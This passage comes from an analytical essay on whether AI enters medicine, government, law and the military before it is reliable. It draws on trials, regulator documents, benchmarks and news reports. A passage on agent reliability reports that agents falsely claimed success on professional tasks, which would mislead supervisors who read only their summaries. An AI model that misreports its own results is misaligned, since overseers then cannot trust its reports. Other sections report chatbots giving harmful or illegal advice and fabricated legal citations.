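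| nH Predict | None | Mainly patients and families | Patients, their doctors and the insurer |
| WISeR | CMS's approval of the contractor | Patients and their doctors, with a small penalty for the contractor | The doctor who made the request, and CMS |

Epic already supplied the hospitals, UnitedHealth bought an established company, and CMS created the market for its contractors, so none of these tools started with undemanding customers and moved on to more demanding ones. A low price helped in some cases. Adding a model to software a hospital already owns costs little, and cheap review lets Medicare examine requests it used to pay without checking. Income averaging similarly let Australia pursue more suspected overpayments.

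Epic's first sepsis model is the clearest case of early entry. Hospitals had more reason to care about its errors than insurers have to care about wrongful refusals, since a missed case of sepsis can lead to a longer stay or a lawsuit. But a hospital can't easily tell when the model has failed to give a warning. Patients with sepsis often get worse, so when one does, the staff have no reason to blame the software.

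A radiologist who disagrees with a device can look at the scan again, so the device's mistakes are easier to catch even when nobody has tested its effect on patients' health. In insurance, the patient and doctor know about every refusal, and many can tell when one is wrong. But getting it reversed in time is difficult, because a patient who needs a nursing facility this week may go home or die before an appeal succeeds.

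## Does AI arrive first where no professional is available?

Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for nursing care has at least seen a doctor who recommended it. Many people have no doctor, and for them even a mediocre AI system might be an improvement. In new-market disruption, an entrant starts by serving people like these, who previously went without.

In *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, Scott Anthony (2025) suggests that a lack of available professionals partly explains ChatGPT's rapid growth. Anthony, who co-wrote Christensen's 2004 forecasts, argues that people in countries with weak health and education systems ask, "Is AI better than nothing at all?" rather than comparing it with a skilled clinician or teacher. He draws a parallel with the transistor, which was at first too unreliable for telephone networks and found its first commercial market in hearing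 aids. Unlike a failed hearing aid, though, a wrong diagnosis may not be obvious to the patient right away.

### Chest X-rays without a reader

Tuberculosis fits Anthony's description well. More than 10 million people develop it each year, and national programmes miss about 3 million of them. Many people with the disease report no symptoms, so an abnormal chest X-ray may be the only sign of it. But a clinic with an X-ray machine may have nobody trained to read the images.

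Software can score each X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, and anyone whose X-ray scores above a chosen threshold then has a laboratory test. A false alarm leads to one extra test, but anyone with tuberculosis whom the software misses gets no second check.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommended that programmes may use software that detects TB on X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation was based on the accuracy of three products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Scott (2025) cites studies in which software was as accurate as expert readers or better. But when researchers gave 12 products the same X-rays, only six matched an experienced reader.

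The software still does less than a radiologist. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists as a drawback that it can't detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis. This limitation matters little if nobody would otherwise have read the patient's X-ray, but it matters a great deal if the patient has lung cancer and would otherwise have seen a radiologist.

Tuberculosis software isn't a clear case of early use. The first products appeared around 2010, so the WHO had about a decade of research to review before endorsing them. But Scott reports that the right threshold for screening whole communities is still unclear, and the choice of threshold has large effects.

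Suppose a programme wants to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and can afford 1,500 laboratory tests. A low threshold catches 90% of cases but also flags 30% of healthy people, so screening everyone would take 3,060 tests. The programme runs out of tests about halfway through and finds about 44 cases. A higher threshold catches only 80% of cases but flags 10% of healthy people, so the programme can screen everyone with 1,070 tests and find 80 cases. The less sensitive setting is better here because the number of laboratory tests is limited.

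### An eye test with targets set in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Yet *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. The trial led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR in 2018, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

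The trial enrolled 900 people at ten such clinics. The staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which expert readers graded without knowing the software's answer. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software so that IDx couldn't alter it.

IDx had discussed the targets with the FDA beforehand. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

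| Measure | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

This is a good-enough threshold written down before deployment, though it is less strict than it appears from the targets. The trial showed that the system catches more than 75% of cases, but its true sensitivity could be a little below 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%.

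Human specialists don't set a very high bar for this task. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33% to 73% of cases. The trial also shows why testing in real clinics matters. An almost identical system had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory study with better photographs and a less demanding standard for comparison.

Like the tuberculosis software, IDx-DR looks for one disease. It did not flag 13 people with other retinal changes, some of whom may have had early macular degeneration. A patient who takes a negative result to mean healthy eyes could skip an exam that would have found the problem.

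*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. It also reports that the maker accepts liability by contract, which gives the maker more reason to prevent errors.

There is also evidence that autonomous screening reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in ACCESS, a randomised trial, every young person with diabetes who was offered an AI eye exam at their regular clinic completed it. Only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way had an exam.

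### A second opinion in Kenya and Nigeria

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officers have to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they make the final decision.

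Penda first audited an earlier version on 100 cases and found no harmful advice. With so few cases, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%.

In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half of its clinical officers the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits, and physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666. Clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. These gains depended on how Penda managed the officers. During the first month, the officers ignored many red warnings, and the fall in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached them and showed each one how often they left warnings unresolved.

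OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A more important limitation is that the reviewers saw only the notes, which an AI tool can improve without improving care.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

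A second trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 people and measured what happened to them. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

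Averages can hide rare but important benefits. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Rare harms are just as hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The model cost $0.04 per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, it would cost $8 in model fees per failure prevented. At that price, a health system might reasonably use the model while its benefit is still uncertain, but only if it keeps looking for rare harms. In both countries a trained health worker saw every patient, so the studies don't show how a chatbot would do alone.

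### Prescription renewals in Utah

AI may soon renew prescriptions on its own in Utah. In January 2026 the state suspended some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could use a chatbot for this. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It then renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor.

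The programme covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. A doctor initially checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that this stage covers the first 250 patients, after which the company can move towards automatic renewals.

When Utah began, it had little evidence that Doctronic's technology was reliable. According to Perrone, the only publication about it was a study by company scientists, in which Doctronic's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 online consultations. That study tested diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still safe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on renewals first. The first phase fits only one of the two descriptions of early entry, because the doctor's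 check does provide oversight.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 recommended renewals that a doctor would not have approved. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

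The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after the state had signed the agreement, and in April it asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to start the next one. In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon.

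Utah defends the programme mainly by comparing it with what patients get now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and that people who stop taking their medicines can die. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy practices often renew prescriptions with little review. The memorandum concedes that this comparison has a serious weakness, because Doctronic treats long-term conditions, for which recent test results and medical records matter most, and Doctronic may have neither.

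Comparing Doctronic with no care at all is right for only some of its patients. All its patients have already had a prescription from a licensed provider, and nearly four in five adults in Utah have a regular source of primary care. For a patient with a doctor, a renewal can also be a chance for a check-up. Alan Smith, who heads the medical board, says that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their health or circumstances have changed.

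The state also found problems after the launch. Its May memorandum called for the chatbot to stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to ask extra questions before renewing blood thinners. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed to cancel both terms for renewals. Under those terms, a patient harmed by a bad renewal might have struggled to recover anything, and Doctronic had less financial reason to be careful.

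A newer Utah programme sets its safety targets in advance. In October 2026 Nolla Health received permission for AI to write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. In the second stage the AI prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Even if none of 500 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 170, though starting with acne makes that uncertainty easier to accept.

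### Medical advice from a chatbot

People can also ask a general chatbot about their health without any hospital or regulator deciding whether the chatbot is good enough. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Some of these users may have a doctor but be unable to reach one at the time.

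Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether such advice helps. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

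The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that people leave out. But the control group shows a flaw in Anthony's question. People without AI can still search the web, ask a relative or use their own judgement, so a chatbot has to beat those options to be worth using.

Mistakes about urgency are the most dangerous. Early in 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on written cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. Someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital is worse off after such an answer, even if the chatbot gives most people good advice.

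### When "nothing" is the wrong comparison

AI doesn't consistently arrive first where professionals are scarce. Most American hospitals already use predictive AI, and they are well staffed compared with a clinic in Nairobi. A system that begins with people who lack a service can also spread to people who have one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two established health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment.

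Such spread isn't always harmful. Suppose 200 of a clinic's diabetic patients have eye disease, and half of them get an eye exam that never misses it. If the other half all accept AI screening with 87% sensitivity, the clinic finds another 87 cases. If it then replaces the eye exams with AI too, it misses 13 of the 100 cases it used to find, but it still finds 174 in total, 74 more than before it used AI.

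The weaker an AI system is, the fewer people have to switch to it from a professional before their losses cancel the gains to people who previously had no help. Suppose a chatbot gives useful advice to 60% of its users, while a nurse on a telephone line gives it to 90% of callers. If 100 people who had no advice start using the chatbot, 60 of them benefit. But if 200 callers also switch from the nurse to the chatbot, 60 fewer of them get useful advice, and the net benefit is zero.

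People sometimes have to switch to AI because a human service closes. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close its human helpline, soon after the helpline's staff had voted to unionise, and continue to offer a chatbot called Tessa. The association said Tessa was not a replacement. Shortly before the helpline closed, the association took Tessa offline too, leaving people who needed help without either service. It did so because Tessa had given users dieting advice, which can make an eating disorder worse. Researchers had tested an earlier version of Tessa in a randomised trial, but the company that ran the chatbot had since added generative AI.

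A government could make a similar choice about doctors. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved both care and patients' health. The evidence for an AI tool that costs a few cents per patient is much weaker, but a health ministry short of money might still buy the tool and postpone hiring the physician. Neither the Penda trials nor the Nigerian study reports that this happened, but each lasted only a few months, too short to show how AI affects hiring.

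Anthony argues that minimising rules would prolong the period in which a new technology does the most harm, and doesn't treat "better than nothing" as a reason to leave AI unregulated. One useful rule would be to record what each user would otherwise have done. Utah's memorandum recommends a partial version of this, in which Doctronic asks patients to share their medical records or speak to a doctor, and records why any decline. If few say they have no previous provider, the state will have less basis for comparing the chatbot with no care at all.

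## Are general-purpose models being given high-stakes work before they are reliable?

The eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018 does one job, so a single trial could show how well it works. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will attempt almost anything involving text or images, and nobody can run a trial for every use. How much a failure matters depends largely on the model's role. A model drafts when it writes something for a person to adopt or reject, advises when it recommends an action to someone who then chooses, and decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

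### What the reliability tests measure

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency measure was used earlier to score the two benefit systems, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to complete a task. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service requests from τ-bench, another benchmark. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

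The agents handled broken tools and new formats well. Many did worse when the same request was worded differently, even though a customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

Stated confidence had become more accurate on average in recent models, but on GAIA it did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. If System B, the less predictable of the two benefit systems, reported 90% confidence in every claim, for example, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff still couldn't tell which 10% of the claims were wrong.

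The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule and the average severity of the violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4% of them.

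An overall score can hide other weaknesses too. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall reliability of 0.79 on one of the two benchmarks, made up of 0.95 for robustness, 0.80 for predictability and only 0.61 for consistency.

The study covers just two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. In a smaller test, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran five agents repeatedly on tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents' reported confidence was useless for deciding what to check. It averaged 32% although they succeeded 93% of the time, and it was no better than guessing at telling successes from failures.

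### Are the newest models more dependable?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to November 2026 on questions most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions cover 136 problems, each in four versions. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a problem correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

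| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does much better because its errors cluster on particular questions, which it tends to get wrong every time. Such errors are easier to manage than random ones, provided someone identifies those questions.

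The test is deliberately hard for models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, and people working alone got about 9% of the original questions wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little to a benefits office that works with text. Scores are also rising fast. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 right in 49.7% of families, and version 5.2 did so in 73.7%, so Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has barely improved may already be out of date for simple questions.

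On longer tasks, agents often fail to repeat a success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs by each of five agents on 66 computing tasks. The agents passed 180 times on their first runs, but in 68 of those cases the same agent failed the same task at least once in its other four runs. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 65.5% of single attempts but passed all five attempts on only 48.8% of tasks.

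The best model for a job can depend on whether anyone checks the work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and every time on 15. A team that can compare several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but a team that has to use whatever result it gets would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

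Agents also misreport their own results, which makes oversight harder. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed that, on 97 professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 17 runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 55. These claims were not necessarily deliberate, but a supervisor who read only the agent's closing summary would have believed them. On the computing tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer such claims than its predecessor.

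None of these tests covers a benefit claim, a safety rule or a military target, but they give deployers good reason to test a model on the work it will do for them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes running such tests with minimum scores set in advance, much as the makers of the eye test did. Without such a test, nobody has shown whether the model is reliable enough for the job.

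### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

In December 2025, staff at the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini writing regulations. ProPublica reported the department's plan to use Gemini for this work the following month, based on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. According to notes of a later meeting, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department didn't need perfect rules or even very good ones: "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes.

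The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. When he had the model draft a proposed rule on a topic the audience suggested, one employee noticed that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. By January the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

This is drafting work, and before a draft rule binds anyone, department lawyers read it, the White House reviews it, and the public comments on it. A court can also strike it down. An error in a proposed rule is therefore easier to stop than one of Robodebt's false debts, which went straight to the person accused. A government that adopts a weak draft is responsible for that choice, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

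The hurdles work only if people have time for them. If an office has 300 hours a week for checking drafts and a proper check takes 60 hours, it can check five drafts a week. One employee producing a draft every 20 minutes could produce 120 in a 40-hour week, leaving two and a half hours to check each. ProPublica found that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", which suggests he wanted more rules as well as faster rulemaking.

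In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can evaluate, and shouldn't use AI where checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again. Ascher supports using models as research assistants and junior drafters but is very sceptical of automating most of the work on a rule.

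Ascher also suggests asking a model the same question several times, since agreement between the answers should give more confidence. But in Kelly and colleagues' results, about half of the models' shortfall on the strict measure came from questions they got wrong on all six attempts. Repeating those questions would only have made the wrong answers look more certain.

People inside the department criticized the plan, as did its former acting AI chief, Mike Horton, who compared Gemini to a high school intern. By July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) was reporting wider concern that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

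### Advice from government systems

The U.S. Department of Transportation is also using AI for advice. Its SMART tool combines 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, doubted that it was wise to introduce the tool at Washington's airports. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with the head of the Federal Aviation Administration eased some of Beyer's worries. A private reassurance is weaker evidence than published test results. We can learn little about general-purpose models from SMART's introduction, however, because it was built for one purpose.

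In 2024 journalists found that New York City's chatbot for business owners said that illegal practices were allowed, including turning away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. No official read its answers before they reached the public, so catching mistakes was left to business owners, who had asked because they didn't know the law.

In December 2024, U.S. federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The White House budget office gave agencies extra time to put the required safeguards in place for most of those 227, so some high-stakes uses were running before their safeguards were complete. But the list is only a rough guide to how often general-purpose models are given high-stakes work too early, because it mixes language models with older tools such as facial recognition, and a late safeguard doesn't prove that a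 system worked badly.

In 2025 the budget office replaced the old labels with "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. That definition fits systems that decide or advise better than it fits systems that draft. An agency could plausibly leave a rule-writing tool off its high-impact list because officials make the final decision, even though a bad pipeline rule could kill people.

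### Invented cases in court

The best-documented drafting failures are in law. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts found invented citations, many of them in filings by people representing themselves.

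An invented case citation is about the easiest AI error to catch. Anyone can look the case up, the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it, and the other side gains by exposing it. Yet so many still reach the court, which shows how little checking people do even when it takes minutes and carelessness can cost them money. Subtler errors, such as citing a real decision that doesn't support the argument, are harder to spot and presumably get through more often.

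Like the AI Incident Database, Charlotin's collection can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

Errors in AI drafts have also ended up in decisions. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious mistakes. Although the AI's role was only to draft, the orders went out without the usual review, so some of what it wrote became the court's ruling. The judges withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors.

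Low prices explain part of this. A free chatbot appeals to someone who can't afford a lawyer, as the theory of new-market disruption predicts. But paid products from established publishers made similar mistakes. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Those tools have changed since, but at the time lawyers who paid more for them still had to check the answers.

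### An arbitrator that drafts

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It first handled construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper, so there are no witnesses to assess. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct its summary, weighs the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then revises the draft as needed and issues the final award.

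Of these cases, this one comes closest to the path Christensen described. The association began with narrow, repetitive and usually modest disputes, had more than 1,500 past construction decisions to build on, and planned to move to larger claims and other industries later. The people affected by the system's errors also choose to use it, which a benefit claimant can't do. Their consent protects the smaller party less if the larger company wrote it into a standard contract before any dispute arose.

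Whether the system only drafts decisions or effectively makes them depends on how the human arbitrators review its drafts. If they change the outcome in 2% of cases, the system might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be approving whatever they get. The association could find out by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's draft. If they then disagreed with the draft in 15% of cases, most of the difference would be due to arbitrators deferring to the AI when they see its draft first. The same test would work for a benefits office or a hospital.

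### Who decides whether a weapon is reliable enough?

In its contract dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic thought its own product wasn't good enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The company sold Claude to the military and accepted most military uses, but its bans included these weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February 2026 that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons would need did not exist. Those objections match both descriptions of early entry.

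Amodei thought such weapons might prove essential to national defence and did not object to them in principle. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable.

The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they didn't plan to use it in the ways Anthropic had ruled out, but argued that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do. That argument has some merit, since voters can't remove a chief executive. But the law allowed a great deal. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve each attack. After Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

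The dispute shows that the military was unwilling to let a supplier's doubts about reliability limit how it could use a general-purpose model, but not that it had let such a model fire weapons.

Advice on targets seems to have come first. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American forces had used Claude, inside a system made by the data company Palantir, to suggest and rank targets in Iran. People still approved the strikes, but how carefully they can check each target depends on how much time they have. If ten officers work 12-hour shifts and the system proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about seven minutes. A model that officially only advises can come close to making the decision when it suggests targets much faster than people can review them.

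The Pentagon has a huge budget and wanted the most capable models available, so price mattered little.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys cover more organisations than individual cases do, but less precisely. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes*, reports on a survey by the American arm of the accounting and consulting firm EY. The survey found that 47% of people who make decisions about AI knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes, the internal reviews meant to catch problems before launch, to deploy AI faster.

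The percentage counts people, though, not AI systems. Suppose 100 organisations each run 20 AI systems, and 47 of those organisations skipped the review for one system each. Then 47 of the 2,000 systems, or about 2%, went unreviewed. If the same 47 organisations skipped every review, the share would be 47%. The figure also doesn't distinguish a marketing chatbot from a tool that screens loan applicants, and a skipped review doesn't mean that the system failed. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in finding the problem. Even so, people have little reason to invent misconduct by their own employer, so bypassed reviews are probably common.

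Anthropic ran a much larger survey, of over 80,000 people around the world. Rabanser and colleagues cite its finding that the most common concern was unreliability, including false answers and the work of checking them. This finding doesn't show how often errors did any damage, or whether the people who worried about errors checked for them.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that agents already advise patients and produce legal documents while nobody can be held responsible for their failures. They support this with reasoning and examples, which don't show how widespread the problem is. They also say that many "autonomous" systems depend on hidden workers who correct the output. If so, reliability would be harder to test, because a system's good record would be partly due to those workers and could worsen suddenly if the company let them go.

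### Does cheap AI reach high-stakes work first?

Models with downloadable weights, which a company can run on its own computers, directly test the price claim. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models of this kind because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The news site The Record covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor.

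The rise of Chinese open models looks partly like low-end disruption. The best ones are some months behind the leading American models, but they cost much less and many buyers find them good enough. The case fits Horn's fourth test badly, because the established firms haven't ignored the cheap end of the market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell small, inexpensive models.

The named companies aren't examples of cheap models in high-stakes roles either. Mistakes in booking holidays, delivering meals and helping programmers can be expensive, but they seldom put anyone's liberty or health at risk. The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, mainly on security grounds. Their report is a warning by politicians about where the models might be used, and it doesn't establish that they are already used there.

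The government and military cases involved leading American models, so the cheapest AI has not generally been the first to get consequential work. But even the most expensive model costs far less per page than a lawyer or a rule writer, and the worry about good-enough AI is based on that comparison. Once AI is that much cheaper than a person, an even cheaper model changes little, as the housing example showed.

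Cheaper models can lead to worse decisions. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the small models at the bottom of the table were far less dependable than the large ones. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' findings on small models' consistency, since a model that always fails also counts as consistent.

Buyers can also make an expensive model less reliable by reducing how long it reasons before answering to save money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right in 67.6% of families at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its low setting. Buyers would see the saving on their first bill but might miss the difference in reliability in a short demonstration, because the model almost always got at least one of the 16 tries right at both settings.

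Unlike lower prices, making a model downloadable reduces its developer's control over how it is used. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude in autonomous weapons because it controlled access to the model. A company that publishes its model's weights can attach conditions to their use, but it can't switch off the copies and may never learn what people do with them.

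## Do licences, liability and human review delay AI until it is reliable?

A developer that has published its model's weights can't stop a reckless buyer, but a regulator might by refusing a licence, a court by awarding damages, or an employee by overruling the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such limits already slow the adoption of AI where its mistakes would be serious. They predict that it will keep spreading slowly in those areas.

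Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning that predict what will happen to people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most of these tools use statistical methods that are decades old, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked facts. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee every way a complex model might fail. They also point to driverless cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely learn from mistakes on a large scale.

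The list shows that institutions are slow to adopt complex methods, but simple methods can be unreliable too. Michigan and Australia falsely accused people by dividing their pay by 13 or 26. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Epic's sepsis model, which did worse in hospitals than in Epic's own tests. This was partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals used the model anyway, so the example explains why complex models fail but doesn't show that the risk of failure delays their use.

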